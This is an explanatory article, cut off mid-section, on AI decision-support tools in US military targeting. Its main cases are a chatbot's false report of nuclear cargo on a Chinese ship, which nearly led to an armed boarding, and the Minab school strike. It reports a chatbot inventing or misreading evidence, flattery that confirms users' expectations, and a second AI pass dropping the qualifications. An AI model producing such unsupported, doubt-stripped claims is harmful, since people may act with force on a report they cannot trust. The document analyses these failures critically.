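# AI tools in military interdiction and targeting: identification errors and the checks against them

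## How militaries identify cargo and targets, and where AI tools enter

Armed forces have to identify something before they act on it. A navy trying to keep weapons from an enemy must pick out the ship that carries them. This is part of interdiction, which means stopping, boarding or diverting a vessel, vehicle or aircraft so that its cargo never arrives. An air force trying to destroy a headquarters must pick out the right building, which is part of targeting, the process of choosing what to attack and with what. For most of the last century, people did nearly all of this work, using photographs, intercepted messages and shipping papers. Software now does much of the sorting, and since December 2025 the United States has been making chatbots available to its whole military workforce.

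Two prominent cases come from the 2026 US war with Iran. The US military nearly boarded a Chinese commercial vessel after an AI system led analysts to believe the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target*. A strike on a girls' school in the Iranian town of Minab killed more than 150 people, most of them children, according to NDTV's *War In The Time Of AI*, and investigators have asked whether outdated intelligence contributed.

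Most of the software in this field is decision support, which informs human decisions about force but does not release weapons. A wrong identification therefore does harm only after people have accepted it, usually several in turn. Whether they catch the error depends largely on what each of them can see.

### From raw information to an operation

Identification starts with collecting information. Satellites and drones take pictures, and listening stations intercept communications and other electronic emissions (signals intelligence). Staff also gather open material such as shipping registers, vessel-tracking data and news reports.

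Analysts then have to interpret this information, which is usually where problems begin. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* separates a target's physical characteristics, which sensors can detect, from its functional ones, which describe what the target does. Function is hard to establish because people can seldom observe it directly, and according to the doctrine, conclusions about it can involve speculation. A photograph shows a roof and a wall, but analysts have to infer how the rooms underneath are used. Cargo poses much the same problem. An analyst has the ship's manifest (the list of its declared cargo, which a smuggler would falsify first), the ports of call, the owner's history and perhaps an intercepted phone call, but nobody has looked inside the containers.

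The analyst's conclusion goes into a formatted intelligence report that circulates to commanders. After that, most people in the chain read the conclusion but not the material behind it.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) describes how the US military develops targets for strikes. Staff who spot a possible target open an electronic target folder, a set of linked web pages that holds the intelligence, planning and legal information about it. Popular Science's *The Pentagon won't say why its targeting manual was released online* describes the folder, which has rules for citing sources, as the evidence that a building is, say, an insurgent weapons cache and not a general store full of civilians. Once the folder meets a set standard, the possible target moves to a list of candidates.

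The next two checks are vetting and validation. In vetting, intelligence agencies examine whether the staff have characterised the target correctly. The commander can request this optional step where the risk of mischaracterisation looks high or where a site may have both military and civilian uses. The doctrine advises against vetting every target because the agencies could not cope, and their findings do not bind the commander. In validation, a board or similar body confirms that the candidate fits the commander's objectives and guidance and complies with the law of war and the rules of engagement. A thorough board will also ask whether the folder describes the target correctly. But the doctrine defines validation in terms of objectives and rules, so a board could correctly apply every rule to a wrong description and pass the target.

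Validated targets go onto a target list, with or without restrictions. A separate no-strike list names protected places such as hospitals and schools, but works only for places that someone has entered and kept up to date. The commanders of the air, land and sea components, along with national agencies, nominate targets from the target list for a given period, often a day of air operations. Staff merge the nominations into one ranked list, and the joint force commander, who has overall charge of the operation, approves it. A military lawyer advises. Planners match weapons to targets and estimate the harm to nearby people and property, and a crew carries out the attack.

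People at each step see less of the evidence than those at the step before. An analyst can look at the intercept or the image itself. A validation board has the folder. The commander has a ranked list and can open the folders behind it, but is unlikely to have time to open them all if the list has several hundred entries. The crew has little more than an aimpoint, which is a set of coordinates. If the first analyst was wrong, nobody at a later step is especially well placed to notice unless the folder records the source and date of the evidence for each claim, a record that intelligence staff call provenance.

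All of this describes deliberate targeting, where staff have time to plan. Dynamic targeting deals with targets found too late to include in the plan, usually within the current 24 hours. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask for the same general rigour in dynamic targeting but accept that staff may know less about a target when they attack it.

### How a boarding differs from a strike

Staff can photograph a factory or barracks again next week, but a ship at 15 knots covers 360 nautical miles in a day, and the chance to stop it ends when it reaches port. The doctrine's example of a time-sensitive target, one that needs an immediate response, is a newly detected, approaching vessel that carries weapons of mass destruction. Only the joint force commander may validate a time-sensitive target, and in doing so accepts a higher risk.

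A large advantage of boarding over bombing is that the team can open the containers, compare them with the manifest and leave. If the intelligence was wrong, the search will probably show it before any damage is done. A bombing allows no such inspection, so the mistake is discovered only after the bomb has hit the people inside the building.

The danger in a boarding is the encounter itself. When armed sailors board a foreign ship, the crew may resist or a warship may come to help. The ship's flag state may have no part in the war and may treat the boarding as an attack on itself. A false report about cargo can therefore start a crisis even if a search would have found only machine parts. A mistaken strike can also lead to escalation, but it kills people before any diplomatic crisis begins.

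Information about fixed sites can go out of date. The regional commands keep target databases in peacetime, and an entry can go unrevised for years while the building changes hands. The extra time available to check a fixed site helps only if someone uses it to look at the site again.

### Three kinds of tool

Classifiers are the oldest AI tools in regular use. A classifier assigns a label, such as "truck" or "radar", to an image or signal, usually with a confidence score. It typically errs by giving the wrong label, either reporting a threat where there is none (a false positive) or missing a real one. Both errors are more likely when the scene differs from its training images. A correct label can also mislead, because "large building" or "truck" does not show what the building or truck is for. The confidence score measures how well the image fits the label, not whether an attack would be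 justified.

Data-fusion platforms combine data from many sources in one display and help staff nominate and process targets. The leading US example is the Maven Smart System, developed by the software company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 by labelling drone imagery, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. Maven takes in data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports and picks out possible targets such as vehicles, buildings and weapons stocks. According to NDTV, the platform then suggests weapons and ranks courses of action, and a person gives the final order or refers the decision up the chain of command. Palantir also says that people select and approve the targets.

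Maven users can identify a target, weigh the options and follow the outcome on one screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said Maven had already replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems (ExecutiveGov, *Cameron Stanley*). According to Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In October the Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands, including the reserves. The Marines had also replaced their manual process for filing situation reports with a Maven application (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

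A fusion platform's errors arise mostly when it combines data from different sources. It may attach a record to the wrong object, or display a ten-year-old entry beside this morning's image in the same format. Two reports that derive from one intercept can look like two confirmations. The combined picture can therefore be false even when every input is true. When the platform has replaced six or ten older systems, there are also fewer places where a second team might have seen something different.

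The newest tools are chatbots with retrieval, which answer questions in prose by drawing on a store of documents. Their typical error is hallucination, a fluent statement that is false or unsupported by the sources.

In practice, a single system can combine all three kinds. Maven contains classifiers, and in March 2026 it also used Anthropic's language model, Claude, although the Pentagon had by then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over limits on military use. An officer relying on Maven may therefore see a classifier's label, an old database entry and a paragraph of generated text, each of which he should doubt for different reasons.

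### How a chatbot answers from documents

A large language model is a system trained to predict text. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete.

On its own the model can draw only on patterns left over from training, which contain nothing about a ship that sailed last week. Retrieval is the remedy. In a common design, a program cuts the documents into passages and converts each into a list of numbers, arranged so that passages of similar meaning get similar numbers. It converts the question in the same way, finds the closest passages and places them in front of the model together with the question. The model then predicts each word from

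P(next word | question, retrieved passages, answer so far).

Retrieval helps because the retrieved passages make words that agree with them more probable. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* describes the Army's recruiting chatbot, Staff Sgt. Star, which draws on a curated store of approved procedures. When the subject is narrow and the store is clean, most questions, such as which waiver an applicant needs, will have an answer on file.

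Retrieval is less reliable for intelligence questions. In an invented example, an analyst asks what a freighter is carrying. The program retrieves a manifest that lists ammonium nitrate fertiliser, an encyclopedia entry on ammonium nitrate as an explosive, and an intercepted call in which a buyer asks about a delivery date. The model may write that the vessel is carrying explosive material for the buyer. Each part of that sentence has a source, but the claim as a whole is unsupported because no document ties the buyer to this ship or the fertiliser to a bomb. The error can also occur earlier, if the program retrieves a passage about another ship with a similar name.

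The formula does not distinguish between words the model copied from a passage and words that merely fit, so both appear in the same grammar and with the same assurance. When the passages hold no answer, the formula still produces a most probable next word. Developers train models to write that the documents do not settle the question, and models often do so, but no step in the loop guarantees it. A human analyst who is guessing will usually write "possibly", which gives readers information about what the analyst knows, but a model predicts that word like any other, and somebody would have to test whether its use is linked to the evidence. Citations help if readers follow them, but a link proves at most that the passage exists or that the program retrieved it, so readers must still open the passage to see whether it supports the sentence.

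Combining documents also makes the tools useful. Garrett Lee, a sales executive at the chip and software company Broadcom, described a hypothetical AI system that combines maintenance, supply and deployment data to infer which units will soon be unready. "No single document contained that assessment," he said in MeriTalk's report. He was warning about secrecy, but his point applies equally to accuracy, because no document states the inference whether it is useful or invented.

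Chatbots enter the process early, when raw material becomes a written report. The report has the usual format of an intelligence product, so the people who later receive it may have no way to tell which sentences a model wrote.

### How far chatbots have spread

The US military is explicit about adopting AI. The Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy dates from January 2026, and in a memorandum that month Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told military leaders to build an "'AI-first' warfighting force across all components" (quoted in Savage Minds' *Perilous Surrender*, a hostile blog essay). The department provides chatbots mainly through GenAI.mil, a portal to commercial models that it opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that special versions of ChatGPT and Grok for that workforce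 followed at the end of August 2026.

Officials give different figures for how many people use GenAI.mil. On 22 September 2026 Mazol said that 1.7 million of the 3 million had used it and that about half a million did so nearly every day, compared with roughly 80,000 users of generative AI in the department when the second Trump administration began (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users' as Pentagon pushes forward*). A day later Stanley gave a figure of up to 2 million users a week, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*, and Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported a higher number still. A weekly count cannot exceed the number of people who have ever used the service, so at least one of these figures is inaccurate, and Mazol's is the safer one to rely on. The department introduced the portal for back-office work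 among other tasks, and all of these figures count every sort of login, including that of a clerk drafting a leave policy.

Mazol said that the department would also put frontier models on its secret and top-secret networks and in its special access programmes. For identification, this matters more than the totals, because signals intelligence and target folders are kept on networks of that kind.

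CIA deputy director Michael Ellis said in April 2026 that the agency had used AI to produce its first intelligence report without human involvement, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). He expected "AI co-workers" in all the agency's analytic platforms within two years. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* adds that the agency had tested 300 AI projects in a year, that the assistants are to draft assessments and verify findings, and that people would still make the important decisions. Both accounts rely on Ellis's statements, and neither gives the report's subject or any measure of its accuracy. The plan to have assistants verify findings deserves some wariness, because a model may well miss the errors in a draft written by a similar model.

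Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes* concludes from patents, procurement records and military journals that China's People's Liberation Army has also designed generative AI tools for intelligence and has probably bought some. In a December 2024 patent application, a state-owned defence institute proposed training a military model on human, signals and satellite intelligence together, for use in every phase of intelligence work. A Chinese contractor claims to have supplied the army with a model for open-source intelligence built on DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, but Recorded Future treats such claims with caution because sellers have reason to exaggerate.

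Chinese military researchers who had adapted one of Meta's Llama models for military open-source intelligence wrote in June 2024 that language models hallucinated too seriously for direct use in such work. Models have improved a great deal since then, so that assessment is out of date. In November 2023, researchers at the Academy of Military Science had called for ways to trace and verify AI-generated content, and that advice is still relevant.

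There is less evidence about other states. NDTV names two Israeli systems, one that identifies buildings as targets and one that identifies people. Homeland Security Newswire mentions reports that Iran used commercial AI models to find and target US bases. If those reports are right, a state can use AI for targeting without building its own system like Maven.

### The case for speed

Officials defend these tools mainly on grounds of speed and volume, and the argument is stronger than their slogans suggest. Maven processes about 6 million pages of text a day, according to officials cited by Terrill. At two minutes a page, reading them would take 200,000 hours, or a full working day for 25,000 analysts, more than any military has. Without machine reading, most of those pages would realistically go unread. Unread pages lead to misidentifications too, because analysts can miss a report that a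 barracks has become a clinic or that a suspect ship unloaded its cargo in an earlier port.

Delay can also get people killed, because a missile launcher that moves before the strike arrives may fire at a city the next day. Stanley, demonstrating target selection in Maven in March 2026, said that the same work once "literally took hours". Financial Express' *What is Autowarcom?* reports that Hegseth, announcing a new command for autonomous warfare, complained that war was "changing faster than the process to support it". Stanley called a slowdown in AI development "unilateral disarmament". If China automates its analysis and the United States does not, American commanders may react to events that their opponents have already understood.

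An Army team cut one reporting task from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds, which its leader said left officials more time to coordinate their response. In principle, time saved on drafting could also go into checking a target folder.

The point about unread pages seems to me the hardest to answer, but it supports a narrower use of software than the current one. It is a strong reason to let software find the relevant document for an analyst, but a much weaker reason to let it write the conclusion.

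The pace of the Iran campaign suggests that the time Maven saved went into striking more targets. Officials say that they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours, about one every three minutes. Stanley credited it with helping to strike 13,000 in 38 days. Staff had probably prepared many of those targets long before, so the figures don't show how long anyone spent on validation. To show that decisions became better as well as faster, the Pentagon would have to publish how often what it hit matched the target folder.

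The limited outside evidence offers little support for the official case. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, studied early military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced harm. The version in The Intercept, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), also reports no evidence that it had improved accuracy. A rise in deaths after a new tool is introduced does not prove that the tool caused it, since the number of strikes and the rules for ordering them can change in the same years. But those who claim that AI makes targeting more precise are responsible for providing the data to support it.

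## Press reporting: the false report about a Chinese ship's cargo

Almost everything publicly known about the near-boarding of the Chinese ship comes from one CNN article, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), which broke the story on 18 September. Many outlets retold the story within days. They added commentary and, in one case, an official statement, but no new witnesses, so their articles are not independent evidence of what happened.

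### What CNN reported

In spring 2026, during the US war with Iran, intelligence reporting about the ship's manifest came from US Special Operations Command Pacific, a headquarters in Hawaii. A special operations command analyst asked a chatbot about this reporting. According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, which follows CNN's account, the chatbot combined open-source information with secret government signals intelligence and produced the false conclusion that the ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

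The analyst then used AI a second time, to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. It circulated across the military, and officers who took it for ordinary intelligence began planning to intercept the ship. Armed personnel prepared to board and aircraft took off. Just before the operation was due to start, officials examined the report more closely and discovered that AI had helped to produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the material on board. They called off the boarding.

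All of CNN's sources are unnamed, and some claims have more sources than others. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War With China* (2026) quotes enough of CNN's report to show how the reporters attributed the main claims, and Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* shows the sourcing for several others.

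| Claim | Unnamed sources |
|---|---|
| The military planned to intercept the ship | Four |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two of the four |
| Military aircraft were in the air | Two, one of whom also described the boarders |
| The report was "entirely false" | One |
| The report "almost started a war" | One, the same person |
| Similar hallucinations had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community | One |
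| The chatbot combined open sources with signals intelligence | No number given |
| The chatbot misidentified the cargo | No number given |
| The analyst used AI again to format the report | No number given |
| Officials found the error just before the operation | No number given |

Three different people therefore support the account of the boarders and the aircraft, which is reasonable sourcing for a secret operation. What happened between the analyst and the chatbot matters most for judging AI tools, but it is harder to assess because it has the least visible sourcing. An officer could know that aircraft took off without having seen the analyst's screen, and none of the retellings mentions a source who had read the exchange.

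Several retellings make the evidence look stronger than it is. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* attributes the details about the boarders and the aircraft to all four sources. The Indian Express attributes one person's two quotations, about falsehood and war, to two different people, which makes that person's opinion look corroborated. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* presents the planned boarding as a near attack.

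### What remains unknown

CNN did not identify the ship. It also did not say where the ship was bound, as the AFP news agency pointed out in The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). CNN referred to "a nuclear weapons program" without naming a country. Some outlets retelling the story, including Homeland Security Newswire, said the cargo was going to Iran, which is a natural guess in the middle of a war with Iran.

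CNN also could not determine what the ship was carrying, which limits what outsiders can conclude from the words "entirely false". The cargo may have been harmless, or it may have been sensitive but not nuclear, such as missile parts. In the second case, the report would still have been wrong, but the navy might have had a different reason to stop the ship.

The chatbot is also unidentified. CNN could not establish whether it was a commercial product or a government one, and a former senior US official told the reporters that internal tools were "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". If so, the two differ mainly in the data they can access. A public chatbot has no access to secret intercepts. If the tool drew on signals intelligence "in government holdings", as Hindustan Times puts it in wording close to CNN's, it probably ran on a classified network.

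The Indian Express instead reports that the analyst fed the chatbot a mix of signals intelligence and open material. He could have done this with any chatbot, although pasting secret intercepts into a public one would be a serious breach of security. CNN's version is the better one to follow, because the Indian Express was retelling CNN's article and cites no source for the change. The difference affects how the analyst could have caught the mistake. If he supplied the intercepts himself, he would have handled them and could have compared them with the answer, but if the tool fetched them, he may never have opened one.

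The date doesn't narrow down the model either. Fortune (2026) reported in early March that the military was still using Claude, which had until recently been the only AI model authorised for classified settings. According to *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, a complaint from a US senator (Warren, 2026), the Defense Department announced agreements on 1 May with eight companies to use their technology in classified systems, but gave virtually no detail about the contracts. MeriTalk lists the eight as SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Reflection and Oracle. "This spring" could mean before or after that announcement, and nothing published points to a particular supplier. Knowing the model would help, because older and cheaper models make more mistakes of this kind than recent frontier models. An error by an outdated model would be weaker evidence about the tools analysts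 have now.

Nobody has published the analyst's prompt, the chatbot's reply or the finished report. CNN says "officials" found the error, while the Indian Express credits "more experienced analysts", again without a source. How they found it and how close the boarding came are also unknown. "Just before" could mean ten minutes or several hours, and personnel preparing to board may be sitting in a helicopter or still collecting equipment.

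CNN's account does not establish whether a scheduled review or one officer's unease led to the error being caught, and this gap affects the lesson of the whole episode. If a review required before every boarding caught it, the procedure worked, though late. If one officer happened to feel uneasy and asked to see the underlying material, a different officer on duty that day might have let the operation go ahead.

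### Three explanations for the error

CNN reported that the chatbot misidentified the material but did not explain why. The chatbot may have invented the claim or misread a real source, or the analyst may have asked a leading question.

The popular explanation is that the chatbot invented the nuclear claim, a kind of error caused by how developers train and test language models. If so, neither the manifest nor the intercepts mentioned anything nuclear. CNN, citing one source, called the error a hallucination, and The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* concludes that the chatbot "made up" its finding. The explanation also fits how the episode ended. Officials settled the matter from documents, shortly before an operation and without opening a container, which would be easy if the claim did not appear in the underlying reporting. But people now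 use "hallucination" for almost any chatbot mistake, so the word is weak evidence about the mechanism.

The second explanation is that a real item on the manifest was misread. Many goods are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military purposes. Vacuum pumps and carbon fibre are used in ordinary manufacturing and in the centrifuges that enrich uranium, so governments control exports of certain types. A manifest's description of such goods is often too short to tell one grade from another. A chatbot might connect a line about pumps to an article about enrichment and report a weapons programme. The error could also be simpler, such as a bad translation or a misunderstood abbreviation.

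CNN's wording, that the chatbot misidentified a material, suggests that the reporting did mention a material and the chatbot described it wrongly. The officials' response counts against the dual-use version, because nobody can clear truly ambiguous goods from paperwork that is itself ambiguous. Had the manifest listed pumps of a suspicious grade, officials would more likely have called the report unproven and perhaps boarded the ship anyway to find out. If the chatbot did misread a source, the mistake was probably plain enough for a person to see on opening the document. This inference relies heavily on a few words from unnamed people, so it is only weak evidence.

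The third explanation is that the analyst may have asked which items on the manifest could support a nuclear weapons programme. A chatbot will usually try to give a helpful answer, and it can find something to list for almost any mixed cargo. Every line of that answer might be true, since pumps can serve a centrifuge plant. The report would then have become false when someone changed "could support" to "is carrying components of". Defense One (2026) describes a Princeton paper from February which found that flattery from chatbots gives users false confidence and keeps them inside their existing beliefs. An analyst working during a war over Iran's nuclear ambitions could easily have expected the cargo to be linked to a nuclear weapons programme.

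The prompt is not public, so no known fact supports or contradicts the idea that the question was leading. A leading question could also have combined with either of the other two possible causes, for instance by causing the program to retrieve articles about enrichment that a neutral question would not have brought up.

On the present evidence, an invention and a misreading are about equally likely, and both are more likely than a genuine difficulty over dual-use goods. What would have prevented the error depends on its cause. Requiring a cited passage for every claim would tend to expose an invention, because there would be nothing to cite. A misread passage would come with a citation that looks sound, so only a reader who opened it and understood the cargo would notice the problem. A loaded question would not show up in the sources, so a reviewer would have to see the prompt. If somebody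 kept the chat log, the retrieved passages and the manifest, an investigator could probably use them to determine the cause within a day.

### What the second use of AI may have hidden

The first use of AI gave one analyst a wrong answer, and the second turned that answer into a standard intelligence report that could be circulated. The Romanian news site Știrile ProTV, following CNN, describes such reports as the kind of document that military officials trust. Writing for the shipping news site gCaptain, Schuler (2026) adds in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional product.

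That trust is ordinarily reasonable. A report in the proper form used to be fair evidence that a trained person had gone through the material, because writing one required going back over the sources. A language model can produce the same form in seconds from any text, including a wrong one. The form is then no longer evidence of that review, but readers still trust it out of habit.

Officials learned that AI had generated the report only when they investigated it, so the document evidently did not make this clear to the people who planned the boarding. They would have had no reason to treat it differently from a report by an analyst who had read every intercept himself.

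Other losses are likely but unconfirmed. A chat normally shows the question, the answer, any qualifications and sometimes links to the sources. A finished report does not include the question. In an invented example, the chatbot's first answer reads: "The listed alloy may be consistent with centrifuge components, although it also has common industrial uses." The analyst asks for a report in the standard format, which calls for a short statement of the main finding. The model writes: "Vessel is transporting components for a nuclear weapons programme." The second sentence is shorter and better suited to a busy commander, but it omits the doubt, which can happen without anyone intending it.

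If the model worked only from the earlier answer, the second pass also could not have corrected the first, because it had no intercept or manifest to compare the claim with. An analyst who received a neat report may still have felt that the finding had held up through another round of processing.

Rushed analysts filling in templates also dropped qualifications, long before chatbots existed. But an analyst who writes "possibly" in his notes and leaves it out of the report still knows about the doubt and can mention it when a commander calls. An analyst who asked a chatbot for the finding and then for the report may not know of any doubt to mention.

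### Why the report was believed

Other circumstances made the claim easy to accept. The United States had gone to war vowing that Iran would not get nuclear weapons, and a ship carrying parts for such a weapon was close to what commanders were looking for. The reported ship also resembled the approaching weapons ship that US doctrine uses as its example of a time-sensitive target. Officers had been taught that waiting in such a situation is also dangerous. Their haste was understandable, since much of it would have been justified if the report had been true.

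According to Știrile ProTV, some longer-serving intelligence officials who spoke to CNN, including some who broadly support military AI, said the technology had put analysts under pressure to produce and share intelligence faster, which made mistakes more likely. One source told CNN that "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster". Several sources said young analysts in particular are used to these tools and more inclined to trust them without enough questioning.

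These remarks are plausible, but they are general impressions, not findings about this case. CNN did not report the analyst's age or experience, or whether anyone had told him to hurry. Older officials often complain about the habits of younger ones when a profession changes its tools. The point about speed is more convincing than the one about youth, because when drafting takes minutes, a supervisor can expect more reports per shift, but checking each one still takes as long as before. Defense One also describes research suggesting that the problem extends well beyond junior staff. Researchers at Wharton found in January 2026 that people who use language models spend less and less time checking the results.

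CNN's sources said that different parts of the government use different AI tools under different safety standards, with no single standard for verifying what the tools produce. A commander who receives a report from another headquarters may therefore not know how that headquarters checked it, even if his own staff are careful.

One source told CNN that hallucinations of this type had not been isolated incidents in the intelligence community since the tools began to spread. The Maritime Executive attributes this claim to "sources" in the plural, but CNN's report cites only one and gives no number of cases, dates or account of any harm. The claim is very likely true if it means only that the tools have given other false answers. If each of the half a million near-daily users of GenAI.mil asked it one factual question a day, and one answer in a thousand contained a false claim (a rate invented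 for illustration), there would be 500 false answers daily. Nearly all would stay in drafts or concern something trivial.

The important figures are how often such a claim gets into a circulated report and how often readers act on it, and the source's remark gives neither. A count of known incidents wouldn't be enough to estimate them, because officials know only about the errors that somebody caught. If a chatbot had wrongly cleared a ship carrying weapons parts, the ship would have sailed on and nobody would have written a report about it.

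### Did it almost start a war?

The source who called the report "entirely false" also said it "almost started a war". CNN's reporters wrote, more cautiously, that any US operation against a Chinese vessel could have risked escalating into armed conflict.

The boarding did not go ahead. Even if it had, war would have followed only if someone had been hurt, a Chinese warship had intervened, or Beijing had decided that the boarding called for a military reply. Each government would also have had to pass up chances to stop after a first clash. It is not publicly known whether Chinese naval forces were near the ship, so outsiders cannot sensibly estimate the probability of a first exchange of fire. A mistaken search of a Chinese ship can end in embarrassment, as it did in 1993, when inspectors looked for chemical-weapon ingredients on the freighter Yinhe and found none.

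The circumstances in 2026 were more dangerous than that precedent suggests, because China had agreed to the inspection of the Yinhe, whereas in 2026 armed Americans would have been boarding during a shooting war. The Maritime Executive says a boarding would almost certainly have caused a significant diplomatic incident, but describes what happened as a mere misuse of resources. The first judgement is sound, but the second understates the risk, since a procedure that allows aircraft to launch on a false report may next time allow a boarding.

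The evidence supports saying that the United States came close to an armed boarding of a Chinese ship on false grounds. This is a narrower claim than the source's. Four people said there was a plan to intercept the ship, and two of them described boarders getting ready, but how close the incident came to war is that source's estimate alone. The source may have had good reasons for it, including knowledge of Chinese forces nearby, but readers cannot check them.

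### What officials have said

Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific responded to CNN's requests for comment, and Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, did not immediately respond to AFP. The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* includes the fullest official reply. An unnamed Defense Department official told the outlet that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports or "alleged operational planning", and that it "remains committed to the rigorous verification of all intelligence inputs".

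This neither confirms nor denies the episode. A spokesman following that policy would give the same answer whether CNN's story was accurate, exaggerated or wrong, so the answer is weak evidence either way. The sentence about verification is more open to challenge. If CNN is right, the decisive check came after military aircraft had taken off, and a department that rigorously checks all its inputs would want to do so before then.

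China's state-run Global Times responded by quoting scholars. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026) quotes Shen Yi of Fudan University, who warned of the risks of putting speed before verification. The article accepts CNN's account and offers no independent information about the ship, although the ship's owner would presumably know what it was carrying that spring.

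The inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of US government departments, are best placed to settle the open questions. Three senators have asked them to investigate, according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*. An inspector with full access could compare the manifest with the report, read the prompt if it survives, and establish who stopped the boarding and why that person checked.

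## A leaked inquiry: the strike on the school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, US missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran near the Strait of Hormuz, and killed more than 150 people. The school stood next to a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a military force that reports to Iran's supreme leader. US target records still listed the school site as one of that force's facilities. Nobody stopped this error in time, whereas officials discovered the false report about the Chinese ship before anyone boarded it.

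The Pentagon has investigated the strike but has not published its findings. The fullest account of the inquiry comes from officials who took part in it and spoke anonymously to Bloomberg. The Los Angeles Times ran Bloomberg's investigation in September as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The officials said two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the building and its grounds.

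Teachers were already sending children home because the war had begun. Many parents had half an hour or less to fetch them, according to Airwars (2026), which collected testimony from survivors and families. Witnesses disagree about the interval between the missiles. One teacher said the second came less than a minute after the first, while a Red Crescent doctor described staff moving pupils into a prayer room and telephoning parents in between. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis from March, counts three strikes. An interval of several minutes, unlike one of seconds, would have given somebody at least a theoretical chance to reconsider.

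### The death toll

Iranian state media reported 168 dead children and 14 dead adults, and Cohen's CNN article *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* repeats those numbers. On 9 April, the prosecutor of Minab County announced a final toll of 156 and said it replaced an earlier figure of 168 dead. He listed 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old fetus. The figure of 168 children may be a misreporting of the earlier total of 168 people. Rescuers could not at first identify about 40 percent of the bodies, which may also explain why early counts were higher.

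Amnesty International puts the death toll at 156, including 120 children, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. In its October update, Airwars names 157 dead, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. A letter that the U.S. Senate (2026) published in July gives a higher total of at least 175 dead, about 120 of them children, and an October letter from members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) repeats the figure.

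The US government has not given its own death count. In March, Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* quoted a journalist who doubted the Iranian figures, partly because local people spoke of 65 dead boys at a girls' school. The school taught boys on the ground floor and girls above, and 73 of the 120 pupils on the prosecutor's list were boys. The Airwars figure has the best support because it is a count of named individuals. The prosecutor's figure is close to it and also fairly credible, since an official who wanted to exaggerate would be unlikely to have lowered the total.

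### How the record went out of date

The military label on the site was probably accurate once, since satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base inside one compound. The site changed after that. The dates below come from Bloomberg's investigation and from a CNN report of 7 July, which Straight Arrow News and IBTimes UK's *'Maximum Lethality, Not Tepid Legality'* summarise.

| Date | Evidence about the site | Reported by |
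|---|---|---|
| 2013 | School and base share one compound | CNN |
| 2016 | A fence divides them, and the school has its own entrance | CNN |
| By 2017 | Work on the dividing walls and entrances appears complete | Bloomberg |
| 2018 | Brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings | Bloomberg |
| 2019 | An analyst notes the changes in a system with no link to the main targeting database | Bloomberg |
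| December 2025 | Dozens of people in the school courtyard | CNN |
| February 2026 | The site enters Maven with its old Revolutionary Guard label | Bloomberg |

The analyst's note from 2019 was the best chance to correct the record, but accounts differ on its content. Bloomberg describes remarks about modifications to the site, while a headline in The Decoder refers to a note that the site was a school. A later reader would have had reason to recheck the site if the note mentioned a new wall, and to take it off the list if the note identified it as a school. Either way, the officers who built the strike list worked from a database that did not contain the note. No public account explains why the note never led anyone to change the official entry.

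People outside the military could have recognised the school. Stewart and Ali, in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*, found archived copies of its website, and the 2018 image was commercially available. A painted playground in an unclassified photograph is about as easy a case as an image analyst will get, although such evidence always looks clearer afterwards, when everyone knows which of several thousand sites to examine. The error lasted for most of a decade because the people who could have corrected the entry did not look at the site again, or looked and recorded what they saw somewhere else.

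### The warnings that commanders set aside

CNN's July report concerns two databases overseen by the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service. The older one, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), stores information about potential targets. The Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), a platform that uses AI, is due to replace it.

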